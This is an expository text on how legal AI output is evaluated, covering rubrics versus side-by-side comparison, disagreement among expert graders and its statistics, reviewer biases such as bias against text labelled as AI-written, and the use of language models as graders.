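A side-by-side comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to use. If two memos both overlook the notice clause in a café owner's lease, reviewers will still prefer one of them, perhaps by a wide margin, even though the owner should follow neither. A memo will also fall in the ranking if next year's memos are all better, even though the memo itself hasn't changed.

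A bare preference gives no reasons either, which is a problem for developers trying to improve a tool and for students owed an explanation of their grade. Asking reviewers to compare one quality at a time helps only if they can judge each one independently. In *SurveyLens*, experts judged the outline, content and references of literature surveys separately, but the pattern of their choices suggested that headings and section titles had influenced their judgment of the content.

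Hwang and colleagues had five experts rank research reports from six systems and checked whether an automatic evaluation agreed. Agreement was moderate to strong when ranking whole systems but weak on individual questions, with a correlation of 0.25. They recommend using overall preferences to rank systems. To check whether an evaluation measures a specific quality, such as how well the citations support a report's claims, researchers should ask experts to judge that quality directly.

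### Qualities nobody listed

The classic objection to rubrics comes from university teaching. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that any list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. Published essay rubrics usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but he had collected more than 50 from such lists. Some essays will therefore have an important strength or weakness that the rubric leaves out, and a grader who follows the rubric must ignore it.

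For instance, a memo might point out that the landlord is about to sell the building, so the café owner can probably negotiate a quick repair. A partner would be delighted, but the rubric above has no points for it. The firm can add a criterion, but then it has to regrade the earlier memos to keep the scores comparable. Some qualities may never appear in a rubric because experts can recognise them but not describe them.

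Sadler thinks more criteria would not solve the problem, because qualities also interact. For example, a confident conclusion is a strength in a memo with solid authority but a danger in one without it. Six criteria form 15 pairs that could interact this way, and adding up points captures none of these interactions.

Adding up points also lets strengths offset failures, as when the memo that tells the café owner to stop paying rent still gets 67%. Sadler describes an alternative, a conjunctive rule, which requires an answer to reach a minimum on every criterion to earn a given grade. Such a rule would make sense for legal work, at least for cardinal errors.

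Sadler also writes that when the total seems wrong, many teachers adjust the scores on single criteria until the sum matches their overall impression. He bases this on conversations with academics and gives no figures for how common it is. If lawyers do the same, their scores on separate criteria may only reflect a general impression. Sadler doesn't consider overall impressions safe either, because fatigue and favouritism, among other things, affect them.

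His article also describes a useful test for a rubric, in which the developer looks for excellent answers that score badly on some criteria and mediocre answers that score well on all of them. If either is easy to find, the rubric is missing something. A firm could run this test with little extra work by having a lawyer grade each memo overall before opening the rubric, and then rereading the memos whose overall grade and rubric score differ most.

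### Combining the two

Evaluators may want to use both a rubric, which can show whether an answer meets the essential requirements, and a comparison, which can pick up qualities that are hard to list. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *CompareDR*, on research reports rather than legal work. They used 40 tasks, nine AI systems and 1,099 human-reviewed criteria. Of these criteria, 776 apply to one report at a time, mostly to check whether it covers what the task required. The other 323 are instructions for comparing two reports, mostly on reasoning, synthesis and readability.

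A model applied both kinds, and its overall verdict matched the human preference for 69 of 80 pairs of reports, the best result of the methods tested. The researchers also used 119 deliberate revisions of reports, for which people had confirmed whether the quality had changed. The hybrid scored 64.2% at telling better, equal and worse versions apart, compared with 37.8% for scoring each report separately.

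These results are encouraging, but the test on the 80 pairs measured agreement with human preferences. If the human judges favoured long or well-organised reports, the hybrid would gain by favouring them too. The final score also averages the two parts wherever a quality has both, so an elegant report can still make up for a missing requirement, which is Sadler's objection to adding points.

For legal work, most combinations remain untested:

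- Lawyers could compare answers with the rubric in front of them. Yang and colleagues suggest this, but their lawyers used one method at a time. Nagl reports that on four US law exams, a model that compared answers with the professor's rubric did no better than one that scored them with it.
- A rubric could reserve up to a tenth of its points for the answer as a whole, on condition that the grader gives a written reason. The memo about the landlord's sale could then earn something. Nagl proposes this and says that it needs testing.
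- Reviewers could compare each new memo with a few older ones whose grades are known, and give a reason for each criterion. A memo that reliably beats one that only just passed would then pass too, which would give comparisons the pass mark they lack.
- A firm could first reject every memo with a cardinal error and compare only the rest. This would stop good prose from rescuing a dangerous memo, and reviewers would spend no time ranking answers that nobody should use.

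## How far experts disagree, and why

Results from both rubrics and side-by-side comparisons depend on who does the judging. When two experts applied the PRBench rubrics to the same answers, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.589. They may have been careless, understood the task differently or held different views of the law, and an evaluator should respond differently in each case.

### Sources of disagreement

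Suppose an AI-written memo advises the buyer of the rattling car that the defect is probably not serious enough to return it. Five lawyers grade the memo out of 10. One gives it a 7, and the other four each give it a 4, for different reasons:

- One skipped a page and missed the memo's best argument.
- One takes about three points more off every memo than colleagues do.
- One thought the memo should include a draft letter to the dealer, which the instructions did not mention.
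- One thinks a constant rattle is plainly a serious defect and considers the conclusion indefensible.

Skipping the page was a slip, and the habitual strictness is a difference in severity. The dispute about the letter comes from unclear instructions. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls instructions ambiguous if they give too little context to show what their author wanted, and vague if they rely on a poorly defined concept. "Grade how useful the memo is" has both problems, since it doesn't specify who will use the memo or define "useful". Only the lawyer who objects to the conclusion disagrees about what is defensible.

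Developers learn nothing about a memo from disagreements caused by slips, differences in severity or unclear instructions, so an evaluator should reduce these disagreements. The lawyer who skipped a page would change the grade after reading it, and a clearer instruction would settle whether the memo needs a letter. One tool can look worse than another just because a strict reviewer read its memos, even though strictness isn't exactly a mistake.

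The dispute about the rattle is informative because no court has decided the point, and the buyer should know that competent lawyers disagree about it. An evaluator who averages the grades or adopts one view as the reference answer loses that information, so it is better to record both views with their reasons.

To separate these causes, an evaluator can have reviewers grade some memos twice, compare their average grades on the same memos, and ask them how they understood the task. If two lawyers still disagree after rereading the memo, checking the law and agreeing on the task, the disagreement is probably real.

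Agreement figures usually mix random errors, which a judge would correct, with individual preferences, which a judge might defend. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had many judges grade the same student papers and found that more than half of the variability in grades came from these two sources.

### How large the differences are

The 1968 figures for law professors, .58 for one grader and .96 for the average of all, come from Klein and Hart's *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*. Contracts professors at 16 US law schools put the same one-hour essay question in their final exams, and each sent in five answers. Every professor then graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale. (The study's abstract implies 16 graders, while Nagl counts 17.)

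Klein and Hart regard the reliability of .58 as high agreement, while Nagl cites it as evidence that graders disagree. Both views are reasonable, because how much reliability is needed depends on how the grades are used. Grades with a reliability of .58 may be enough to compare the averages of two large groups of students, but they are a weak basis for failing an individual student.

In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note*, Hufeld (2024) had 23 people grade 15 German beginner exams. They gave 230 grades in all, 15 or 16 per exam. The graders had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. Nagl reports that the highest and lowest grades for an exam were on average 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale. The pass mark was 4, so many of these students could presumably have passed or failed depending on who graded them.

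The gap between the highest and lowest grades overstates the usual difference between two graders, though, because a group of 16 is more likely than a pair to include someone unusually strict or generous. If the grades for each exam roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 6.47 points among 15 or 16 graders corresponds to an average difference of about 2.1 points between any two of them. That is still enough to decide whether a student near the pass mark passes or fails. Judging by BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, graders don't seem to agree much more when the writers are more experienced. Its blind reviewers had an ICC of .63.

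Agreement also depends on what the experts have to judge. For Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, language models played the mediator and the parties in simulated civil disputes. Nine legal experts then rated the results on five-level scales, with three experts and 50 cases for each question:

| Question | Average kappa between experts |
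|---|---|
| How satisfied are the parties? | 0.34 |
| How far do they agree on the key issues? | 0.53 |
| How likely is the dispute to go to court? | 0.61 |

Satisfaction is hard to judge from a transcript. The experts had to rate a party's true feelings, and the scale's "low" level includes people who accept the outcome outwardly but regret it. Litigation risk probably leaves more visible signs, such as a rejected offer. But a different group of three experts answered each question, so part of the gap may come from the experts rather than the questions. The parties were also language models, so there was no real person's satisfaction to check the ratings against.

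### How many graders are enough

Averaging several grades reduces the influence of slips and severity. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula above follows from how averaging reduces error. A share r of the variation in one person's grades comes from the answers, and the remaining 1 − r is that person's error. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, so the share of variation in the average grade that comes from the answers is r / (r + (1 − r)/k). Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the formula.

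With the figures for the law professors, it gives:

R = 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28 ≈ 0.96

This matches the published value, and 16 graders also give 0.96. To find the number of graders needed for a given reliability, one can solve the formula for k:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For a reliability of .90, this is 0.90 × 0.42 / (0.58 × 0.10) ≈ 6.5, so an evaluator would need seven graders.

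| Graders | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | .58 |
| 2 | .73 |
| 3 | .81 |
| 5 | .87 |
| 7 | .91 |
| 17 | .96 |

The first few extra graders help most. Going from one to three adds .23, while going from seven to 17 adds only .05.

The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If the second grader sees the first grade before assigning their own, the two errors are probably related, and the average is less reliable than the formula predicts. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that graders share, such as a tendency to overrate long answers.

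The formula also treats real disagreement as error. If half of all lawyers would give the memo on the rattling car an 8 and the other half a 3, the average grade from a large panel will be close to 5.5. That average would be a very precise measurement, but no one on the panel would give the memo that grade.

### When the grading rule is silent

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the Thai bar exam. Three certified examiners wrote three questions on company and partnership law and the model answers, then independently graded the same 15 essays from 0 to 10 under the official grading rule.

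The rule combines two judgments, whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 7 or 8 points with good reasoning but at most 1 point with unusable reasoning. The rule doesn't cover answers that reach the correct conclusion but leave out the decisive provision.

Three essays had this problem. Part of the question was whether a seller could demand payment from a company for refrigerators, and the model answer relied on a good-faith exception in section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code. The candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule in section 1023. At least one discussed good faith without citing section 1023/1.

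| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested essay 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Contested essay 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Contested essay 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average of the 12 other essays | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

The last row helps separate Examiner A's general strictness from the dispute about the rule. A was about 0.7 points stricter than the average of B and C on the other 12 essays, but 5.6 points stricter on the three contested ones, so general strictness explains only a small part of the gap. Carelessness is also unlikely, because A gave the same kind of essay a very low grade three times.

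Krippendorff's alpha for the three examiners was 0.36 across all 15 essays but 0.73 without the contested ones. Most of the disagreement was about one point, so the 0.36 alone could mislead a reader into thinking the examiners were unreliable in general.

The Bar Council could add a clarifying sentence to its rule, and the examiners would presumably follow it, but someone would first have to decide which view the rule should adopt. Examiner A's view makes sense if a lawyer must be able to name the law that decides the case. The view of B and C makes sense if sound legal reasoning matters more than a section number. Telling reviewers whether a memo needs a draft letter doesn't require such a choice. The Bar Council can choose between the examiners' views, but it should first know that qualified examiners disagree.

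Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models grade the essays using the same question, rule and model answer. None consistently graded the contested essays as Examiner A did. Twenty-two of the models gave these essays an average of at least 5 points, and 16 of those averages were between 6 and 8, the range of Examiners B and C. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came closest to A, giving the three essays 5.5, 1 and 0.5 points. But its grades across all 15 essays had a correlation of only 0.22 with A's, so it was not a reliable substitute for A's strict grading.

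The three models that the researchers studied most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, had an alpha of 0.77, about twice that of the examiners. The models looked much more consistent overall mainly because none of them took the strict view, so their higher alpha doesn't mean that they graded better. Without the contested essays, the models' alpha was 0.79 and the examiners' was 0.73, a small difference for 12 essays.

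The evidence comes from three examiners, and all three contested essays have the same omission. It shows that a qualified minority view can be missing from a large group of models, but not how often this happens. Newer models might respond differently.

### Testing the majority vote

Researchers often treat the majority vote of several experts as "ground truth". This can work well for slips. If each of three lawyers independently misjudges a simple point 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time.

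On the contested Thai essays, the majority vote would make 6 to 8 points the correct grade and treat Examiner A's grades as errors. But that result depends on who sat on the panel. Suppose a third of all qualified examiners share A's view, and an evaluator picks three at random:

- In 30% of panels, nobody holds the strict view, so the evaluator never learns that it exists.
- In 44%, one examiner holds it and loses the vote, as A would have.
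- In 26%, at least two hold it, and the "ground truth" for the same essay becomes 1 or 2 points.

A larger panel would make the vote more stable, but the vote would still measure which view is more popular among examiners. This could help a candidate predict a grade, but it wouldn't show that the less popular view is wrong. The German rule on defensible alternatives exists to protect candidates from that inference.

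Using the examiners' average grade as ground truth causes a different problem. The examiners gave the first contested essay an average of 5.3 points, and the three closely studied models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Measured against the average, the models would look almost perfect, although every examiner's grade differed from each of theirs by at least one point.

Majority voting also affects which model a developer chooses as a grader. If the developer picks the model that agrees most with the majority, they will reject a model that grades like Examiner A, even if it applies A's view consistently. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this selection method builds in the majority's reading. The developer may then use the chosen model to grade thousands of essays without applying A's view to any of them.

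Voting can even make reviewers worse at finding omissions. Suppose a memo misses an exception, and each of three lawyers has an independent 40% chance of noticing. At least two will notice 35% of the time, so a majority vote catches the mistake less often than one lawyer would. At least one will notice 78% of the time. Of the three lawyers who reviewed the memo for the café owner, only one noticed that the client wanted to stay in her premises. A vote would have removed that point, although anyone could confirm it by opening her email. Checking a lone objection against the file or the law is better than voting on it.

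### Accepting more than one grade

Some of this information is lost before anyone counts the votes, because most rating forms use forced choice, meaning that the reviewer has to pick one rating even if several seem reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases in which the grading criteria have several valid interpretations, so a reviewer may consider more than one rating reasonable. They call this rating indeterminacy.

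Suppose ten lawyers have to pass or fail a memo, and six pass it. The lawyers could have reached this result in at least two ways:

| | Chose "pass" | Chose "fail" | Consider "pass" reasonable | Consider "fail" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Ten undecided lawyers | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

In the first case, four lawyers would object to using the memo. In the second, nobody would object to either using it or rejecting it. The votes are identical, so no statistical method can distinguish the cases using only the votes. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves more generally that even if reviewers make no mistakes, their forced choices reveal the full range of ratings they accept only if the form has a separate option for every combination, such as "either is reasonable".

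Guerdan and colleagues propose asking reviewers to mark every rating they consider reasonable, and call the marked ratings a response set. An evaluator can then check whether a model's grade is one that experts accept, or compare how often experts and the model endorse each rating.

An evaluator may choose a different model grader depending on whether raters must pick one rating or can give a response set, which includes every rating they consider reasonable. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method of comparing forced choices sometimes selected a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. One reason is that people and models can break ties differently. If lawyers tend to fail a memo when in doubt and a model tends to pass it, they will seem to disagree even when they consider the same ratings reasonable. These results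 don't show how much response sets would help with legal memos.

For the first contested Thai essay, the accepted grades might be 1, 7 and 8. A grade of 5.5 would then match none of them, although it is close to the average. But each examiner gave only one grade, so it is unclear whether Examiner A considered 7 points unreasonable or found the case close and chose the low grade. The two possibilities have different consequences for the candidate, and one extra question on the grading form would have distinguished them.

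A response set is a weak test if reviewers mark too many grades as reasonable, because almost any model will then pass. The evaluator also has to decide how many experts must accept a grade before it counts. If at least half must accept it, Examiner A's view may be excluded again. If one expert is enough, a grade that someone gave after skipping a page also counts. A response set therefore works best when reviewers give a short reason for each grade they accept, so that the evaluator can remove mistakes and keep defensible views.

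### Reducing disagreement without hiding it

Some causes of disagreement have well-known remedies. Exam boards have graders practise on the same scripts before they start. They also mix in scripts with known grades to catch graders who become stricter or more lenient over time. More detailed instructions help too. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* that law exam grading is more objective with a scheme that assigns points to each part of the solution.

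A grading scheme doesn't remove every difference between graders, because they can read the same criterion differently or apply it more strictly. Nagl cites a study in which shared criteria did not make law grading consistent when the graders had not discussed how to apply them. German examination law allows examiners to set their own standards for a task, as long as they apply them equally to every script. An evaluator comparing AI tools has less reason to accept such differences and can have every reviewer grade some memos from each tool.

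Discussion is the most effective way to reduce disagreement, but it can also remove legitimate disagreement. The lawyer who gave the café owner's memo 7 points had overlooked the notice clause. If the other two lawyers pointed it out, she would probably correct her mistake by lowering her grade. But she might also drop her point that the client wanted to stay, only because she had been wrong about the clause. The three lawyers would then agree more closely, but their assessment would no longer consider what the client wanted.

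Akarajaradwong and colleagues did not have the examiners practise together before grading, because this would have erased the disagreement they wanted to study. Alpha was 0.36 for all three examiners but 0.76 for Examiners B and C alone. If B and C had persuaded A to grade as they did, the published figure would probably have been at least 0.76, but nobody would have learned anything new about the essays, and readers would not have known that the rule had a gap.

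In adjudication, another expert decides when two graders disagree. The NextGen bar exam in the US combines it with independent double grading for written answers. Adjudication produces the single result that a candidate needs, but the adjudicator can differ from an earlier grader as much as any other grader can. Hufeld mentions a German case in which the deciding grade was six points below the first examiner's. Unless the adjudicator explains such a decision, an outsider can't tell whether the first examiner made a mistake or held a different view.

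Evaluators can get most of the benefit of discussion and still preserve dissent by fixing the order of the steps:

1. Each reviewer grades alone and gives reasons, and the evaluator saves these grades.
2. The reviewers discuss large differences. Anyone who changes a grade states why, for example "I missed clause 12" or "I thought the memo needed a letter".
3. If they still disagree, each of them says whether the other view is defensible.
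4. An adjudicator decides if the use requires one result, and the evaluator keeps the rejected view and its reasons next to the final grade.

The evaluator should report agreement before and after reviewers discuss their grades. If kappa rises from 0.4 to 0.9 because most reviewers realized they had missed a passage, the final grades are probably better. If most reviewers changed their grades because a senior partner spoke first, the original grades may be better evidence.

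## Biases in expert review

Comparing reviewers' scores shows where they disagree, but it doesn't reveal a bias they all share. If all of them are impressed by confident prose, for example, the evaluator sees only that they agree. Recruiting more reviewers doesn't help, because averaging their scores removes only the errors that differ from one reviewer to the next.

Suppose each grade is the sum of three parts: the memo's legal quality, a bonus for polish that every grader gives, and the grader's own error. Suppose also that the three parts are unrelated and have the same variance. The ICC then counts the bonus as a real difference between memos, because the graders agree about it:

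ICC = (quality + bonus) / (quality + bonus + error) = 2/3

Without the bonus, it would be only 1/2.

| | ICC | Correlation with legal quality, one grader | Correlation with legal quality, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared bonus | .50 | .71 | .95 |
| Shared bonus for polish | .67 | .58 | .69 |

The biased graders agree more but measure quality less well. Ten of them together do slightly worse than one unbiased grader.

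Some biases that reviewers share, such as being equally generous to every memo, don't change how the memos rank. A bias for or against certain authors is worse because it can determine whether an AI tool ranks above a lawyer.

### Lawyers and the AI label

*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024) tested whether lawyers judge a document differently when they think AI wrote it. It used two one-page acknowledgements of debt in Czech, one of about 200 words and a more detailed one of about 250. People wrote both without AI.

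The 75 participants, 33 lawyers and 42 law students, each read both documents. In Group A, the brief document carried the label "AI-generated" and the detailed one "human-crafted". Group B saw the opposite labels. Nobody knew that both documents were human work. Participants scored each one from 1 to 5 for correctness and for language, with these results for correctness:

| | Human label, average | AI label, average | Human label scored higher | AI label scored higher | Tied |
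|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (39 people) | 4.87 (detailed) | 4.00 (brief) | 26 | 0 | 13 |
| Group B (36 people) | 4.50 (brief) | 4.44 (detailed) | 9 | 7 | 20 |
| Both groups | 4.69 | 4.21 | 35 | 7 | 33 |

Nearly all of the gap in the 35 to 7 total comes from Group A, where the human label was on the document that people generally preferred. In Group B, the effects of the label and the extra detail roughly cancelled out. Comparing the same document's scores under the two labels gives a cleaner estimate. The AI label lowered the brief document's score by 0.50 points and the detailed one's by 0.43, about as much as the extra detail raised scores.

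The language scores show the same pattern, averaging 4.55 for the human label and 3.97 for the AI label. However, the published counts for language are inconsistent. Two equal scores are a tie whether they are sorted by label or by document, but the article gives 26 ties by label and 37 by document. For correctness, the two tie counts differ by only one.

Students seemed more sensitive to the label than lawyers did. The human label came out ahead 21 times to 2 among students and 14 times to 5 among lawyers, but the difference could easily be chance. The evidence for lawyers alone is also fairly weak, since 19 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 5 about 6% of the time.

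Another problem with the design is that the survey always asked about the AI-labelled document first. If people are stricter with the first document they score, some of the apparent label bias is an order effect. Swapping the labels between documents doesn't correct for this, because whichever document had the AI label still came first.

The participants' comments suggest that labels bias judgments of drafting quality more than judgments of whether a document meets the legal requirements. Nobody criticised either document for failing to meet those requirements, whatever its label. The complaints about AI-labelled documents concerned matters such as wording, structure and missing detail. So a question like "does it state the amount owed?" may be less prone to this bias than "is it well drafted?", at least for a document this simple.

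### Later studies of labels

Lawyers have become much more used to AI since the survey in early 2024, so the penalty may have shrunk or even reversed. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with lawyers. The later evidence comes from other kinds of readers and is mixed.

Several studies still find a penalty for text that readers believe is AI-generated. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged how well texts captured a literary style. They chose the AI text 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the researchers had swapped them. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) found that readers marked down creative writing when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. Several attempts to reduce the effect failed. The closest case to professional review is Fiedler and Döpke's experiment on German academic theses.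 According to *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), their evaluators preferred identical texts when the label named a human author.

Other studies find no penalty for an AI label. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026), 254 people rated a very short story with a human label, an AI label or no label, and the labels did not systematically change the average ratings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice whatever the label said. But 31% of them failed a recall check, so many may not have noticed the label.

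Attitudes probably explain some of the variation. Todasco found that people with a favorable view of AI were more willing to recommend stories labeled as AI-written, but their attitude made no such difference for stories labeled as human-written. A panel of lawyers who volunteered because they like AI tools might therefore be biased in the opposite direction from the Czech participants. Evaluators who hide who wrote each text don't need to predict the direction of the panel's bias.

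### Hiding the author, and when it fails

Blinding is the standard remedy for label bias. The evaluator removes names and file data, puts all answers into the same template and doesn't tell reviewers who wrote them. Blinding works only if reviewers can't work out the author from the text itself.

Suppose reviewers correctly guess the author with probability p, and take d points off anything they believe to be AI work. AI answers then lose p × d points on average, while human answers lose (1 − p) × d. The remaining bias against AI is the difference:

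remaining bias = d × (2p − 1)

If reviewers guess at random, they are right half the time and the bias disappears. If they are right 75% of the time, half of the Czech difference of 0.48 points remains, or 0.24 points.

The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) concludes that people on average don't reliably tell AI content from human content better than chance, and that text is harder for them than images or voices. A few reviewers may still be good at it. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, one of the three blinded evaluators was leading a law firm's AI transformation and knew the typical style of AI-written legal text. The researchers reported that person's judgments separately from those of the two practising attorneys.

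A reviewer who suspects AI everywhere will catch a lot of it, so a high detection rate doesn't by itself show skill. *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025) reports that participants with intermediate expertise correctly identified an AI-written document 63.2% of the time, but the human document only 31.6% of the time. The average is 47.4%, about what guessing would give.

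An evaluator can check the blinding by asking reviewers, after they have graded, who they think wrote each answer and how they could tell. If most are right, the blinding has failed. Showing that the guesses affected the grades is harder, because the grades can also affect the guesses. In the requirements study, 57.1% of people who rated the AI document "fully complete" identified its author, compared with 43.9% of those who gave the human document the same rating. The researchers suggest that people may associate completeness with AI.

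Rewriting all answers in one neutral style would hide more clues, but it could also introduce errors or remove clarity that the original author deserves credit for.

Reviewers should submit their grades before they learn who wrote each text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that when expert writers learned they had preferred an AI-written text, some questioned their own idea of good writing. Such doubts may be sincere, but grades revised after the authorship is revealed are no longer blind.

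### Grades that reviewers have already seen

Anchoring occurs when people's judgments shift towards a number they have already seen. Suppose a second lawyer would give a memo 8 points, but settles on 6 after seeing that a colleague gave it 4. The gap between their scores shrinks from 4 points to 2, and their average falls from 6 to 5. The first lawyer's judgment now has three times as much influence on the average as the second's.

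Expert reviewers may agree more when they can see an earlier reviewer's judgment, though the evidence for this comes from school exams. *A review of literature on item level marker agreement* describes checks in which senior examiners re-marked scripts with the first mark visible, and the two marks generally correlated above 0.95. Both studies that collected these figures acknowledge that seeing the first mark may have raised them. Nagl also cites a 2007 study by Vidal Rodeiro in which graders who marked second agreed more with the first grade when they could see it. There is no obvious reason lawyers would be immune to this effect, but that is an inference from studies of teachers.

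The remedy is independent double marking, in which two examiners grade a script separately and the exam board combines their marks. The *Review of double marking research* (2014) describes this as acknowledging that a script may not have one true score. Double marking takes twice the reading time and doesn't remove a bias that both examiners share. According to Nagl, Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2002 that federal constitutional law does not forbid showing the second examiner the first grade, so that law doesn't require the marking to be independent.

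A grade suggested by an AI system could anchor examiners in the same way. Nagl therefore advises them to form their own view before they look at it. This adds no work if they have to read the script anyway, but it removes the time savings that make the suggestion attractive.

### Polish, jargon and overall impressions

AI-written legal text is usually fluent, so a bias toward fluent text could matter a great deal. In Karp and colleagues' study of the Polish appeal chamber's exam, the official jury at first thought the three AI-written judgments were legally valid, and GPT-4.1's looked almost exactly like a professional's work. The jury later failed all three, so careful reading overcame the first impression. A reviewer with two minutes per answer might have missed the flaws.

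Courts may be seeing more filings that cite real cases and sound confident but show little sign that a lawyer thought about the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes this increase, but it is a commentary and doesn't count the filings.

Legal jargon also correlates with higher grades. Nagl cites a 1972 study by Linn, Klein and Hart of law school essays for this, so the evidence comes from legal experts. But students who know more law probably use more legal terms. To separate the effect of jargon from that of legal knowledge, an evaluator could have a lawyer rewrite a memo in plain English without changing the law, then give the two versions to different reviewers. If the plain version gets a lower grade for legal accuracy, the reviewers are rewarding the jargon.

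The same test would detect a halo effect, in which a reviewer's overall impression affects the scores for separate criteria. A reviewer who likes how a memo reads may also give it high marks for research without checking the cases. There is little direct evidence of this among lawyers. The nearest finding Nagl cites is from education, where Greifeneder and colleagues (2010) showed that graders favour legible handwriting.

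Reviewers can limit the halo effect by grading one criterion for all the memos before starting on the next, or by having one person grade the citations and another the reasoning. With five criteria and 20 memos, the first option means going through all the memos five times. High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect, because a careful lawyer tends to be good at both research and writing.

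Length needs its own control, since it accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the "excellent" answers in JudgmentBench. One solution is to adjust the answers before comparing them. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes a blind comparison in which researchers matched the AI answers to the length and structure of the law professors' answers. Matching makes the comparison of content fairer, but the result applies to the adjusted answers. In a test of everyday use, a tool should lose points if it normally writes four pages when one would do.

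Calibration can help with all of these effects if the practice texts are well chosen. A good set would include a polished memo with a serious legal mistake and a clumsy one that is legally correct. If the set contains only polished good memos and clumsy bad ones, reviewers can match the official grades by judging the style, and they will agree with each other more often without becoming less biased.

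### Order and fatigue

Graders can be drawn towards grades they have already seen. Nagl's evidence for this includes a 2011 study by Attali of essays graded in sequence. This finding also comes from education, but it suggests that an average memo might do better after a strong one than after a weak one.

The usual remedy for order effects is to randomize the order separately for each reviewer. In side-by-side comparisons, half the reviewers can see the AI answer first and half the human answer. If appearing first adds five percentage points to an answer's chance of winning, both kinds of answer get that advantage equally often, and it cancels out in the totals. But randomizing doesn't correct any single judgment, so it doesn't help a firm that has one lawyer compare one pair of memos.

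Tired reviewers may skim, or grade more harshly or more generously as the day goes on. Mixing in scripts with known grades, as exam boards do, can reveal this drift, but not whether it comes from fatigue or something else, such as learning from earlier scripts. The method is also harder to use with legal memos than with short exam answers, because a lawyer who reads the same ten-page memo twice will probably recognise it. An evaluator can instead place the memo early in some reviewers' piles and late in others', then compare the average early and late grades across many reviewers.

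### Who chooses the tasks and pays the reviewers

Even with all of these precautions, the result can be misleading if the company that sells the tool also designs the test. Suppose two tools are equally good overall, but the gap between their scores on any one kind of task varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the vendor of one tool tests 20 kinds of task and publishes the five on which its tool did best against the other, its published lead will be about 5 points on average, even if every reviewer graded blind and honestly.

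A vendor can also write a rubric that rewards what its tool does well, or compare its latest version with a competitor's old one. Nobody seems to have measured how much such choices affect published results in legal AI, and missing information makes the choices hard for outsiders to judge. Nagl points out that Harvey published two benchmarks without any figures on agreement between graders. The grading may have been sound, but readers can't check it.

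Paying reviewers is reasonable, since few lawyers would grade hundreds of memos for free. The risk of bias is greater if the reviewers are also the vendor's customers or hope that the vendor will hire them again. A flat fee agreed in advance removes the most direct incentive to favor the vendor, but reviewers may still hope for more work.

Reviewers can have an interest in the result even if no vendor pays them. *Reading Between The Lines* discloses that its third evaluator had previously helped develop legal simulation tools. Academics have interests too. Nagl, for example, develops rubric-based graders and acknowledges that this may have biased his survey in their favour. To limit the risk, he recorded the same information about every study, including his own.

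Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers see where to be careful, but they still have to guess how much it affected the results. It is better to have someone outside the vendor choose the tasks before any tool has run on them, and to have a second panel regrade a random sample of answers. The vendor should also report every task it tested. Publishing the tasks would let outsiders repeat the test, but developers could then train their models on them, and tasks based on real client files may have to stay confidential.

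## Language models as graders, checked against experts

Careful expert review takes too long for most large tests. Grading all 13 models in Legal Research Bench, for example, takes roughly 50,000 yes-or-no verdicts. At one minute per verdict, an attorney would need about 840 hours, so Drozdov and colleagues had a language model do the grading. A model can do this overnight at little cost and doesn't get tired, but someone first has to show that its grades are right.

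### What the grader gets to see

To use a model grader, an evaluator writes a prompt that contains the task, the answer and instructions, and asks for a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read, such as a number or a letter. The main choice is what else to include in the prompt.

Some evaluators give the grading model no guide. *TrustJudge* (2025) contains a typical prompt for comparing two answers this way. The model has to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, explain its view briefly and then choose A, B or a tie. It must not favour an answer because of its length or position. Such a prompt contains nothing to help the model decide whether a lease gives the landlord 60 days for repairs, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

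A model can grade an answer by checking it against a reference answer. In *GPBam* (2026), a test on German public law, each grader gets the case, the reference solution and an essay, and returns a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The grader may mark down a defensible alternative because it departs from the reference.

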